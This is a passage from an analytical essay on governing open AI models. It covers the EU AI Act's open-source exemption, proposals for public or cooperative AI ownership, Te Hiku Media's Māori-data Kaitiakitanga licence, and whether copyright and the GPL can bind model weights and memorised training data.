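Withholding also leaves the strongest models with the companies that made them, which then decide who may use them and what counts as dangerous. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power and attributes this to the computing power needed to train and run strong models. He says open models only partly address the problem because they need computing power too. He is right that having a model's weights does not give anyone the means to pretrain the next one.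 But a partial remedy still matters, because any company with the hardware can host an open model, whereas a closed model's developer controls who hosts it.

A public body that tested models and published its reasons would take from companies some of the power to decide which models to withhold. Users could argue with its decisions, which they can hardly do when a company decides privately. They would still have to trust the testers, who would need the same access to closed models as to open ones.

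### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open developers from some requirements, except for the most powerful models. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from both requirements if they license the model for anyone to use, modify and distribute, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

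This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of which training consists. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

By this rule, a model with 70 billion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. StarCoder's base model, with 15.5 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, used roughly a hundredth of the threshold compute.

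Above the line, open and closed developers have the same duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties don't forbid an open release, but some are hard to meet with open weights, since the developer cannot see most incidents. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, recognises that released models are hard to monitor. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

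Özcan and colleagues also feared a system in which closed models face careful scrutiny and equally capable open ones do not. The Act avoids this for models above its computing threshold, but that threshold does not measure danger. A developer that trains on the output of a stronger model needs far less computing to reach a given ability, so a dangerous open model could fall below the threshold. The European Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but people may already have downloaded it by then.

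The Act also restrains uses directly, and some of its bans resemble RAIL clauses. Slashdot quotes crime prediction as an example of what RAIL licences forbid. Article 5 of the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, and an open-source licence does not exempt a system from that ban. Legislators chose the ban and public authorities enforce it, so enforcement does not depend on a developer's willingness to sue. Stallman wanted something similar when he left fraud to the criminal law. But the Act shares the weakness he saw in a licence clause against torture, because it does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

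## The case for public or cooperative ownership instead of licensing

The AI Act restrains developers, but it gives users no say in which models developers train. A licence doesn't either, because it only sets terms for people who receive a copy of an existing model. Some critics of open AI conclude that users need a stake in the resources behind a model, held through a public body or a cooperative. These resources are computing power, data, skilled staff and a way of reaching people.

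### What openness leaves in the same hands

The founding statement of this view is "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in *Nature* in 2024. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes an earlier version, which described AI's costly resources as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". The argument has five steps:

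1. An open model can offer transparency, reuse and the chance to build on it. The most open models offer all three, and outsiders can examine and experiment with them.
2. A model is only one part of an AI system. Making and selling one also takes data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power.
3. A few companies dominate these other parts. Nvidia makes most of the chips and the proprietary software that runs on them. The main frameworks for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. Large firms can also pay for the many people who label data and correct a model's answers.
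4. Releasing a model changes none of this. People who build on it still rent computers from the same firms and often reach customers through them.
5. Openness alone therefore does not reduce the concentration of power, and it can increase it, because the firms get free improvements from outsiders and an argument against regulation.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) later added to the fourth step in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They point out that a company hosting a model also collects users' questions and corrections, which help it train the next one. An open-source programmer who uses a closed coding assistant supplies this data whenever she explains a bug to it. When many firms host an open model, this data is scattered among them, and the model's developer may see little of it.

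In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) divides AI into layers and concludes that open weights change little if people run them on privately controlled computers and cannot see the data. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) also doubt that an idea of openness taken from software fits systems as complex as AI.

Market evidence since 2024 partly rebuts the argument. Competition among hosts keeps the developer of a popular open model from dictating its price, which meaningfully reduces the developer's power. But a few closed developers still receive most of the spending on Vercel's gateway, and companies still decide which large models to train. Widder and colleagues' claim seems too strong for the use of models but about right for their production.

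Their argument also does not extend to public ownership. They wanted antitrust enforcement and privacy law to accompany openness, and a government could provide both without owning any computers, so the case for ownership needs separate support.

### Public computing and public models

Tan and colleagues compare AI to highways, libraries and water. They want public money for running and fine-tuning models as well as for pretraining, because weights are of little use to people who cannot run them. They also want publicly accountable institutions, such as national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, to host and maintain the models. One nonprofit already uses donated computers to offer free access to public models, including Switzerland's Apertus. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which has a stake in the proposal.

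*Public AI* (2025), a white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets a more definite goal of always having at least one fully open model that comes close to the best proprietary ones. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI*, a summary from the publisher, calls this the "capstone model" and adds smaller specialised ones. According to AcaWiki's *Public AI White Paper*, a public institution would coordinate the computing, data and models.

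The people who decide what to train on public computers are mostly researchers. Teams apply to a supercomputing centre for time, and those it chooses design the models. Taxpayers fund this process, but users have no vote in it. Garrido-Merchán judges such arrangements using the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. One of her tests is whether the people who live under the rules can help to change them. The National AI Research Resource, an American scheme for sharing computing power and data with researchers, does well on monitoring but badly on this test.

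Grants to many teams also divide the available computing power. Tan and colleagues report that European countries successfully trained a series of models for their own languages, but no project had enough computing power for a frontier model. A capstone model would pool that power, but someone would then have to choose one design for everybody, which makes the lack of a vote more serious. A later policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung calls for "meaningful public control", which could mean control by a minister, a board of experts or an assembly of citizens.

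A public funder could use a grant agreement to require developers to share their improvements to a model. Unlike a copyleft licence, this requirement would not depend on anyone owning a copyright in the weights. Principles for public AI on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, would attach conditions to the use of public computers and require those who benefit to keep public value from becoming private. But a grant agreement would bind only the team that received the computing time. Anyone who later downloaded the model would owe only what its licence required.

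Supporters disagree about that licence. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, recommends permissive licences for publicly funded work. Under such a licence, a company could improve a public model and keep its version closed, which the reciprocity principle aims to prevent.

### Data trusts and data cooperatives

Data trusts and cooperatives start with the data people already supply. In a data trust, people pool their rights over their data and hand them to a trustee, who must by law act in their interest. Garrido-Merchán describes a version with many competing trusts, so that people who dislike one trustee's terms can move to another. How much more say they have depends on whether they can also instruct the trustee.

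A data cooperative resembles a credit union. Its members own it, vote on its rules and share what it earns. If 50,000 people with diabetes pooled their glucose readings, they could vote to let a university train a model on the data in exchange for the model's weights, and to deny an insurer access. None of them could negotiate those terms alone, because one person's readings are worth almost nothing to a developer.

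Members of a data cooperative would decide who may train on their data, but not what to train. They would still need someone with computers. Garrido-Merchán therefore expects data cooperatives to last only if they partner with a source of computing power, and adds that a large cooperative struggles to monitor its own members.

### Models as digital public goods

The United Nations defines a digital public good as open software, data, content or AI that helps to meet the UN's development goals and respects privacy and other laws. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank started in 2019, keeps a register of these goods and tests candidates against nine requirements, including an approved open licence and a design that anticipates and prevents harm. The register had 241 entries in early 2026.

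Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, asked why AI was almost absent from it. The Asian Development Bank commissioned the assessment, and the United Nations University published it in July 2026. The researchers ran a workshop, reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They then surveyed 37 people to see whether the interview themes held more widely.

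No AI system had yet received formal recognition. The researchers suspect that the openness requirements, especially for training data, do not suit systems built on private or sensitive records. They would grade the openness of each component, whereas the Alliance's advisers had recommended a simple test of whether a model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. The advisers also rejected RAIL licences as too hard to enforce.

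In the interviews, experts disagreed over licensing and public provision. Some wanted a government or nonprofit to host AI and guarantee access for everyone, as with water or electricity. Others said that users of an open system should never have to deal with a third party. In the survey, access without interference by third parties scored highest of the attributes, at 4.70 out of 5, and being free of charge scored lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared more about cost.

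The survey also found that respondents who gave more weight to whether a system was strictly open source gave less weight to its public benefit. Stinckwich and colleagues consider this a tension that any standard must resolve. The survey had 37 respondents, so the pattern may be due to chance. It also measured what experts value, so it is not evidence that open systems benefit the public less.

Their recommendations go well beyond a register to include a plan for public-interest access to computing, and funding that depends on regular reports of results. Under certification alone, the developer and its funders choose what to train, and the Alliance judges the result afterwards.

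| Proposal | Who decides | By what procedure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing time | A supercomputing centre picks the teams, and each team picks its model | Competitive applications | Taxpayers |
| Capstone model | A public institution | Still to be settled | Taxpayers |
| Data trust | A trustee, but only about use of the data | Legal duty to the beneficiaries, who may be able to instruct or leave | Beneficiaries, data users or a grant |
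| Data cooperative | The members, but only about use of the data | Votes | Members, helped by what the data earns |
| Digital public good | The developer | Certification after the fact | The developer's funders |

### Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, or iwi. It began as a radio station in 1990 and built up thousands of hours of recordings of fluent speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so in 2018 it got public money to teach computers the language. *Kaitiakitanga*, a conference talk, reports that the charity gathered more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The resulting speech-recognition system is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

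Te Hiku then declined to make the data open. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), says that most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so by releasing everything they would "allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". This is close to Widder, Whittaker and West's argument, but it comes from people who expected to lose out. A licence may give everyone the same rights, but a company with a data centre can do far more with them than a village school can.

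The alternative is a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, without claiming to own them, and any benefit must go back to those people and to keeping the language alive.

A firm that wants to transcribe interviews in Māori can ask to use Papa Reo, the service through which other programs can send recordings to Te Hiku Media's tools. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the firm may get access if its intentions fit *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that the firm must also sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech. The firm then sends its recordings and gets transcripts back. As the submitter, it keeps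 guardianship of the recordings and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

The ban on building collections protects the community's position, because without it the firm could run thousands of hours of audio through the service and train a competing model on the transcripts. The licence for Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's own transcription tool, expressly forbids this.

Restricting reuse may also have helped Te Hiku get material that an open project could not. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ agreed to give Te Hiku recordings from its archive on condition that nobody profited from the access or reused the recordings beyond what the two had agreed. RNZ could hardly have set those terms for a dataset that anyone can download.

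### Guardianship and copyleft compared

Copyleft and the Kaitiakitanga licence both address the fear that a company will take shared work and give nothing back. Copyleft lets a company use the work on the condition that it shares in return, while Te Hiku requires the company to get permission first.

| | Copyleft | Kaitiakitanga licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The freedoms of everyone who receives a copy | The community's authority over its language data |
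| Who may use the work | Anyone, for any purpose | Those whose purpose Te Hiku accepts |
| Whom it excludes | People who want to distribute closed versions | Anyone Te Hiku refuses, and anyone with a forbidden use |
| What a dissatisfied user can do | Fork it | Try to persuade Te Hiku or the iwi |

The last row shows what the community gives up. A Māori programmer who thinks Te Hiku has made a mistake has no right to take a copy and develop it separately. If she belongs to one of the five iwi, she may have some influence over its guardians, but many Māori, who make up about 17 per cent of New Zealanders, belong to other iwi. The licence also does not grant freedom 0, so it is not a free-software licence.

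The Kaitiakitanga License is effective mostly because Te Hiku Media holds the archive and controls access to the service, so it can refuse a request without going to court. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's privacy law does not recognise collective rights, and thinks communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. The licence also cannot stop a company from using Māori speech it collects elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its criticism of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper as "another case study in Colonisation".

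Other language communities have chosen differently. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) presents a licence with open and commercial parts for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language. Income from the dataset pays speakers to record more. *Swivuriso* (2025) describes another South African speech dataset, which its makers released under an ordinary Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. They warn that such licences can undermine community ownership, but evidently thought wide use was worth the risk.

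### Slow states and poor cooperatives

Critics of public AI expect it to be slow, wasteful and easy for private interests to capture. Tan and colleagues reply with the examples of GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN, the European physics laboratory. These show that public bodies can do difficult things, but not that they can keep up with a field in which a year-old model is badly out of date. Tan and colleagues also admit that Europe's public models are still unremarkable beside the leading open ones. Instead of competing, a public body could host and adapt models that companies release, but it would then depend on those companies.

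A project can be captured even when many groups share control of it. Stinckwich and colleagues cite criticism of MOSIP, a registered digital public good that governments use to build identity systems. According to that criticism, MOSIP's community is nominally open to many interests, but private governance within it may be too weak to protect people from harm.

A deeper objection is that the state and the users are different people. Kukutai recalls that the government suppressed the Māori language for decades, and that the 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori. In 2026 a Māori organisation launched its own data-storage network, which National Indigenous Times' *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* describes as entirely independent of government sites. Yet the government paid for much of Te Hiku's speech technology while the community kept the decisions, which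 answers the objection better than any promise of public control does. This arrangement worked for speech tools in one language, but a government might want more say over a model that cost a thousand times as much.

Members of a cooperative can make decisions but seldom have the capital to carry them out. One Māori speech project can run its voice model only because a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power. For a frontier model, a cooperative would need backing from a government, a bank or a very large membership, and a government or bank would probably want some control in return.

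### Whether the institution has to last

Defenders of licensing also reply that an open licence needs no institution to sustain it, as OpenWrt's volunteers found once they had the code. A public laboratory can lose its budget after an election, and a cooperative can go bankrupt or fall out with its members. Someone interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues made the related point that global public goods have no sovereign state to pay for their upkeep.

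A community can also express its wishes in a licence long before it can afford a data centre. *Terms of Care* (2026), which studies data governance with disability communities, treats open-source licences as a practical starting point because writing one makes a group state its values and its worries about later use.

Tan and colleagues would answer that software can be stored on a disk for years at almost no cost, while a model is useful only if somebody pays to run and update it. This is true of a model offered as a service, but another host can put an old copy back into use.

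A public body can combine the protections of ownership and licensing by releasing the models it trains under a free licence, as the principles on the OECD's website call for. If the body later fails, users keep its last model but lose the means of making the next one. Te Hiku cannot protect itself this way, because an open release would end the control it exists to keep. Its protection lasts only as long as the five iwi can keep an organisation running.

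## Whether a licence can legally bind a model

Te Hiku Media can refuse a request because it holds the recordings, but a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer withhold them, so the licence restricts users only as far as a court would enforce it. People often call a model "GPL" without saying whether its developer released it under the GPL or trained it on GPL code, and the law treats these cases differently. A developer who wants to impose terms on a model's users needs a right in the weights. A programmer who wants her licence to cover a model trained on her code has to show that the model copies or derives from her code, and that the developer needed her permission. In both cases, the wording of the licence, usually written for programs, also has to fit what people do with models.

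### Copyright in the weights

Under US copyright law, only a human can be an author. Stephen Thaler tested this rule with a picture that an AI system had made without his help. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) recounts that a federal court ruled against him in 2023 and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of people who write prompts. It compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the person describes what she wants and the system determines how to carry it out.

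In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) apply this reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of individual values without anyone choosing them. Henderson and Lemley conclude that most weights probably lack the human authorship that copyright requires. They add that copyright might not cover weights even if they had an author, because US law excludes any "process" or "method of operation", and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

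Copyright protects binaries even though hardly anyone can read them. Henderson and Lemley argue that binaries differ from weights because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, so the binary still carries her expression, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written program. This is persuasive for a model pretrained on a scrape of the web. It is less so for a small model whose developer wrote every training example, though even that developer did not choose the values of the weights. The argument is a prediction, and they cite no ruling on weights. Lemley has defended AI companies in copyright suits, but this argument would deprive such companies of control of their models, so his clients' interests do not explain it.

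A developer might try to own the weights indirectly. US law protects a collection of data if someone selected or arranged it creatively, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available counts as creative. A developer could also write some text, train the model to memorise it, and claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. To win, it would have to argue that models contain copies of their training data, which AI companies usually deny in court. The code that runs a model is ordinary software, and a licence can bind people who copy it, but users can generally load the weights with other software.

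Authorities in the European Union also tie copyright to human involvement, and respondents to a 2024 EU Council questionnaire generally agreed that this involvement must be significant. Chinese courts have been more generous. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) describes a case in which a court protected a news article generated by Tencent's Dreamwriter software because people had selected and arranged its data and parameters. Much of a model developer's work is also choosing data and settings, so a Chinese court might find an author for weights where an American court would not. This could matter a good deal because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. But copyright is territorial, so a developer with rights in China might still have none against a user in the United States.

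### The database right and contracts

The EU has a separate right that protects investment in a database and does not require an author. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) suggest in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* that this right could cover weights, which they describe as a collection of numbers that anyone can retrieve one by one. A court might reject that description because a single weight, unlike an entry in a railway timetable, is useless on its own. The Database Directive also reserves the right for makers based in the EU, so it might help Mistral, which is French, but not DeepSeek or Meta.

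A contract does not depend on copyright. Meta requires people to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page, and most US courts enforce such agreements if users had reasonable notice of the terms. However, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Suppose a developer gives Ann a model on condition that she publish her improvements, and Ann posts a copy online without the terms. Ben downloads it, improves it and sells the result as a closed product. If the developer owns copyright in the weights, Ben needs permission to copy them, and the only permission available requires him to publish his improvements. If nobody owns that copyright, Ben needs no permission and has promised nothing. The developer can then sue only Ann, and the loss is hard to calculate. The court in Jacobsen v. Katzer recognised this problem. According to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly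 re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so many people are in Ben's position.

Even Ann might have a defence. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, if they assert rights equivalent to copyright. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeal court held that a simple contract between two parties does not create such rights, and many courts followed it. Henderson and Lemley think the trend has begun to reverse, particularly where a contract restricts the copying of material that copyright does not protect. A promise to publish improvements might withstand this defence better than a ban on copying, because copyright alone never obliges anyone to publish. When they wrote, no developer had gone to court to enforce a model's terms of use, so no court had had to decide whether the defence applies to them.

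A clause that forbids people to train rival models on a model's output might also fail because it restricts competition. US courts have refused to enforce copyrights whose owners used them to ban customers from competing, including one ban that was meant to last 99 years. Henderson and Lemley think terms on responsible use have a better chance, but they say copyleft "becomes relatively meaningless" without copyright.

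### Whether a model contains its training data

An author whose work was used as training data has to show that her work is in the weights, whether or not anyone owns them. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it learned from. The judge in Kadrey v. Meta called that claim "nonsensical". A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original, and weights, being numbers, seldom resemble a written work. But by July 2026 no US court had decided whether a model contains a copy of a work that it has memorised.

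Lemley and Cooper base their answer on experiments in extracting books from models. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than 95 per cent chance of producing exactly the next 50. The result for George Orwell's *1984* was similar. Thousands of attempts failed to extract any significant part of the novel *Sandman Slim* from models trained on it. Other books can be extracted only after hundreds of tries. The older Llama 2 70B had memorised much less of Harry Potter than Llama 3.1 had, so findings about one model may not hold for another.

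Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by asking how easily someone can extract it. A person can produce *Hamlet* with a word processor, but only by typing in *Hamlet*, so the word processor does not contain the play. Llama 3.1 70B needs only a short prompt to produce Harry Potter, so a court would probably find that it contains a copy. This test is workable for one famous book but hard to apply to a whole model, because each of millions of works would need its own answer, and the answers could change as researchers found better ways to extract text. Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

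European courts have already ruled on the point, and they disagree.

| Case | Court and date | Does the model contain copies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | No | Before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Yes, of song lyrics by nine writers | Under appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court, July 2026 | Yes, of six musical compositions | Not final |

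GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce well-known German lyrics almost word for word. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the Munich court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and concluded that they were in the model's parameters, even if only as probabilities. OpenAI relied on the European exception that lets developers copy works in order to analyse them. The court replied that the exception covers copies made to assemble a dataset. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports the court's view that lyrics that remain in the finished model no longer serve any analysis.

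A few days earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not contain or reproduce them. The disagreement may be partly about facts, since Lemley and Cooper point out that the London court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The English position may soon change too. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was to hear Getty's case that week.

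Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, argued that its weights represent only learned patterns. The Munich court compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, which loses some detail but is still a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs "as parameters or other data structures" in the model, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports. The same court decided both of GEMA's cases, so the Suno judgment adds more detail than independent support.

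The Munich court also ruled on training that Suno had done in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that only collecting societies can bring such a claim in Germany, so this would not help a programmer whose code an American company had used for training. She might have a stronger claim over the model itself, since the court held that hosting memorised works on German servers infringes copyright in Germany.

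These rulings affect users of open weights as well as developers. If a model contains a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the model copies the book. Lemley and Cooper note that a company could infringe by putting an open model on its server, even if nobody prompted the model for the text, although the company might have a fair use defence.

### Fair use and the Copilot case

Two federal judges in California applied fair use to the training of language models in 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. The Kadrey judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so other authors might do better with more evidence.

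The leading decision against fair use concerns Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search tool with material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The trial court rejected fair use mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. The federal appeal court for the Third Circuit affirmed the result on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and its decision to give any protection to Westlaw's headnotes, the editors' short summaries of the points of law in a case.

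A GPL library's author might use the Ross ruling to argue that a coding model replaces her library. She would have some difficulty showing harm to the market for a program that costs nothing, though the court in Jacobsen accepted that a free program can bring its author benefits other than money. If she loses on fair use, her licence's conditions do not matter.

The courts have not decided this question in the best-known case about open-source code. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, coding tools built on models that learned from millions of projects on GitHub. On 16 September, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of part of the suit in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). That part relied on a law against removing copyright notices and similar information from copies of a work. The court held that the tools "create new works" which never had the notices,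 so they removed nothing. Katzer, by contrast, had copied files from DecoderPro and left out the authors' names.

The programmers also made an argument about the code used in training, but the court refused to consider it because they had not properly raised it before. The decision makes it harder to complain about missing notices in a model's output. It leaves open whether a company that trains on GPL code must follow the GPL.

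European law on output may be moving the other way. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion, too, concerns what a model produces, not what its weights contain.

### The Linux kernel model

The small MIT-licensed model that reproduces the Linux kernel is a good test of these rules because almost nothing about it is in doubt. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, the model's developer calls it a compressed form of the kernel and asks whether someone could drop 5 per cent of a copyleft program's files, compress the rest and release the archive under Apache 2.0.

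If Henderson and Lemley are right, the developer owns no copyright in the numbers because training produced them, so the MIT licence gives nobody a permission they lacked. But the kernel's programmers still own what they wrote, and the model was built to store it. Under Lemley and Cooper's test the model would contain a copy of the kernel, and the Munich court would presumably agree. Even the London judge's reasoning would be hard to apply here, because it depended on Stable Diffusion not storing Getty's pictures. Fair use looks hopeless for a model that does nothing except reproduce the kernel. Anyone who distributes the model therefore needs the kernel programmers' permission, which means following the GPL.

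It is less clear what source code the distributor would have to provide. If the weights are just another encoding of the kernel, the kernel's own source files are enough. If they are a new work based on the kernel, the distributor must provide the form people prefer for modifying that work, which might include the training program. A copyleft claim through the training data could therefore succeed and still give users only the code they already had.

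A general chatbot that has memorised a few GPL files is a harder case. The developer of the kernel model later gave GPT-4o and a file from the current kernel as an example. A judge would have to decide whether the whole model, with billions of weights, derives from that file. An order to stop reproducing the file, like the order about Suno's songs, seems much more likely than an order to publish the model.

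### How the GPL's terms apply to models

The GPL's wording raises a separate problem for models. Version 3 defines the program it covers as a copyrightable work, and defines modifying as copying or adapting the work in a way that requires copyright permission. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, these definitions do not apply to them, whatever the developer intended. The table assumes that a court has found copyright in the weights.

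| What someone does with a GPL model | Is the result derived from the model? | Does anyone else get a copy? | What must they release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it and distributes the result | Probably | Yes | The new weights, and perhaps data and code |
| Trains another model on its output and distributes that | Probably not | Not of the original | Probably nothing |
| Fine-tunes it and offers hosted access | Probably | No | Nothing |

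Copyleft fits fine-tuning best, because the new weights start as a copy of the old ones. In court, the dispute would be over what counts as "source code", which depends on the already disputed question of what the preferred form for changing a model is. A company that sells fine-tuned weights could hand them over and keep its training data private, and the original developer would have to argue that the weights are not enough.

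Some people distribute only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users apply to the original weights. An adapter need not contain any of those weights. Lemley and Cooper discuss a loosely similar case, Micro Star v. FormGen, in which a company sold new levels for a video game. The level files contained none of the game's pictures but specified which ones the game should display, and the court held that the files infringed the game's copyright. However, they infringed because of the copyrighted pictures they called up, and weights may have no comparable content.

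A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights. Version 3 of the GPL covers a program's output only if the output itself counts as a covered work, and ordinary chatbot answers do not. Duan and colleagues mention SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model fine-tuned on text generated by Llama 3.1. One could call this distillation and treat the small model as derived from Llama. Another reading, which fits the GPL better, is that Llama was never part of the training and its licence does not cover the small model.

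The GPL's limits are clearest for hosted access, because the licence does not count it as distribution and lets people run copies privately. Even if a court followed the Munich ruling and found GPL code inside a hosted model, the GPL would let the company keep that copy on its servers. The company would have obligations under the licence only when the model sent a user a substantial piece of the code.

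Other words are misleading because machine learning uses them differently. The GPL allows separate programs on the same disc, which it calls an "aggregate", to have different licences. In federated learning, "model aggregation" means blending several sets of weights into one, after which they are hard to separate. Duan and colleagues decided that the GPL's aggregate clause should not apply to model aggregation.

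### Licences written as rules

Duan and colleagues had to make many such decisions, because their licence-checking program needs rules and not prose. Each rule lists an action, the form of the work that goes in and the form of the work that comes out. One GPL rule covers combining code with other code. It classes the result as a derivative, requires a compatible licence, and attaches five duties if anyone publishes the result:

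- include the licence
- keep the notices
- disclose the source
- state the changes
- add no terms that conflict with the GPL's freedoms

To apply this to models, they stretched "source code" to include weights and training text. They also matched each machine-learning step to the nearest licence term according to how much of the input ends up in the output. They chose broad readings to catch every possible risk, and the program reports fewer problems without them.

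One test combined PhoBERT, a model under the AGPL, with a Chinese model under the GPL and offered the result as a paid service. The program put the combination under the AGPL and reported two duties to disclose source code. It reported neither duty when the combined model's output was sold instead.

Duan and colleagues also scored licences for clarity when applied to models. The AGPL got 3.5 out of 4 and version 3 of the GPL got 2.5. Most open-source licences lost marks because they have no clauses on machine-learning activities and do not cover hosted access. Duan and colleagues gave their own licences the full 4, using criteria they had written themselves.

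They conclude that a licensee can close a GPL model "without violating any terms". This is right for a company that offers only hosted access and probably right for one that distils the model, but it goes too far for one that sells copies of a derived model. Under their own broad rules, that company must disclose the source unless a judge decides that "source code" cannot mean weights. A judge might well decide that, but the developer who chose the GPL could still argue for disclosure.

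### Copyleft under each combination of answers

| | The model contains copies of GPL code | It contains none |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone owns the weights** | The model's developer and the programmers can each impose copyleft, and their terms may clash | The developer can impose copyleft, but the programmers cannot |
| **Nobody owns the weights** | The programmers can enforce the GPL for the code in the model, but the developer can rely only on contracts | Neither can impose copyleft, and users are free of both |

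If a court accepts a fair use defence, the programmers' position in the left-hand column is weaker. The ordinary GPL binds only people who distribute copies, so even the top left-hand cell does not cover most commercial use of models.

The United States is probably in the bottom row. Most GPL code leaves no extractable copy in a model, so most disputes fall in the right-hand column, except those over programs that a model has memorised thoroughly. Germany belongs in the left-hand column under the Munich judgments and England in the right-hand column under Getty, though appeals could change either placement. China may belong in the top row.

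If nobody owns the weights, Meta's conditions on Llama and the use restrictions in RAIL licences would have little force against anyone who got a copy from a third party. That person could run the model for any purpose, change it and pass it on, which comes close to the four freedoms without a free licence. But a company could also take a community's model, improve it and sell the result as a closed product, as computer makers did with the X Window System.

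Weak copyright also mainly hurts developers who publish their weights, including any community that hoped to use copyleft, because they lose control over how the weights are used. A company that offers only hosted access loses very little, because it can keep its weights secret.

Stronger copyright would make copyleft enforceable again, but it would strengthen restrictive licences equally. If a court let a volunteer project enforce share-alike terms on its weights, the same ruling would let Meta decide who may use Llama. Similarly, if a court found that models contain copies of their training data, programmers could enforce the GPL against a closed model that contains their code, but a publisher could also demand that volunteers take down an open model that contains its text.

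## Whether model licences are obeyed and enforced

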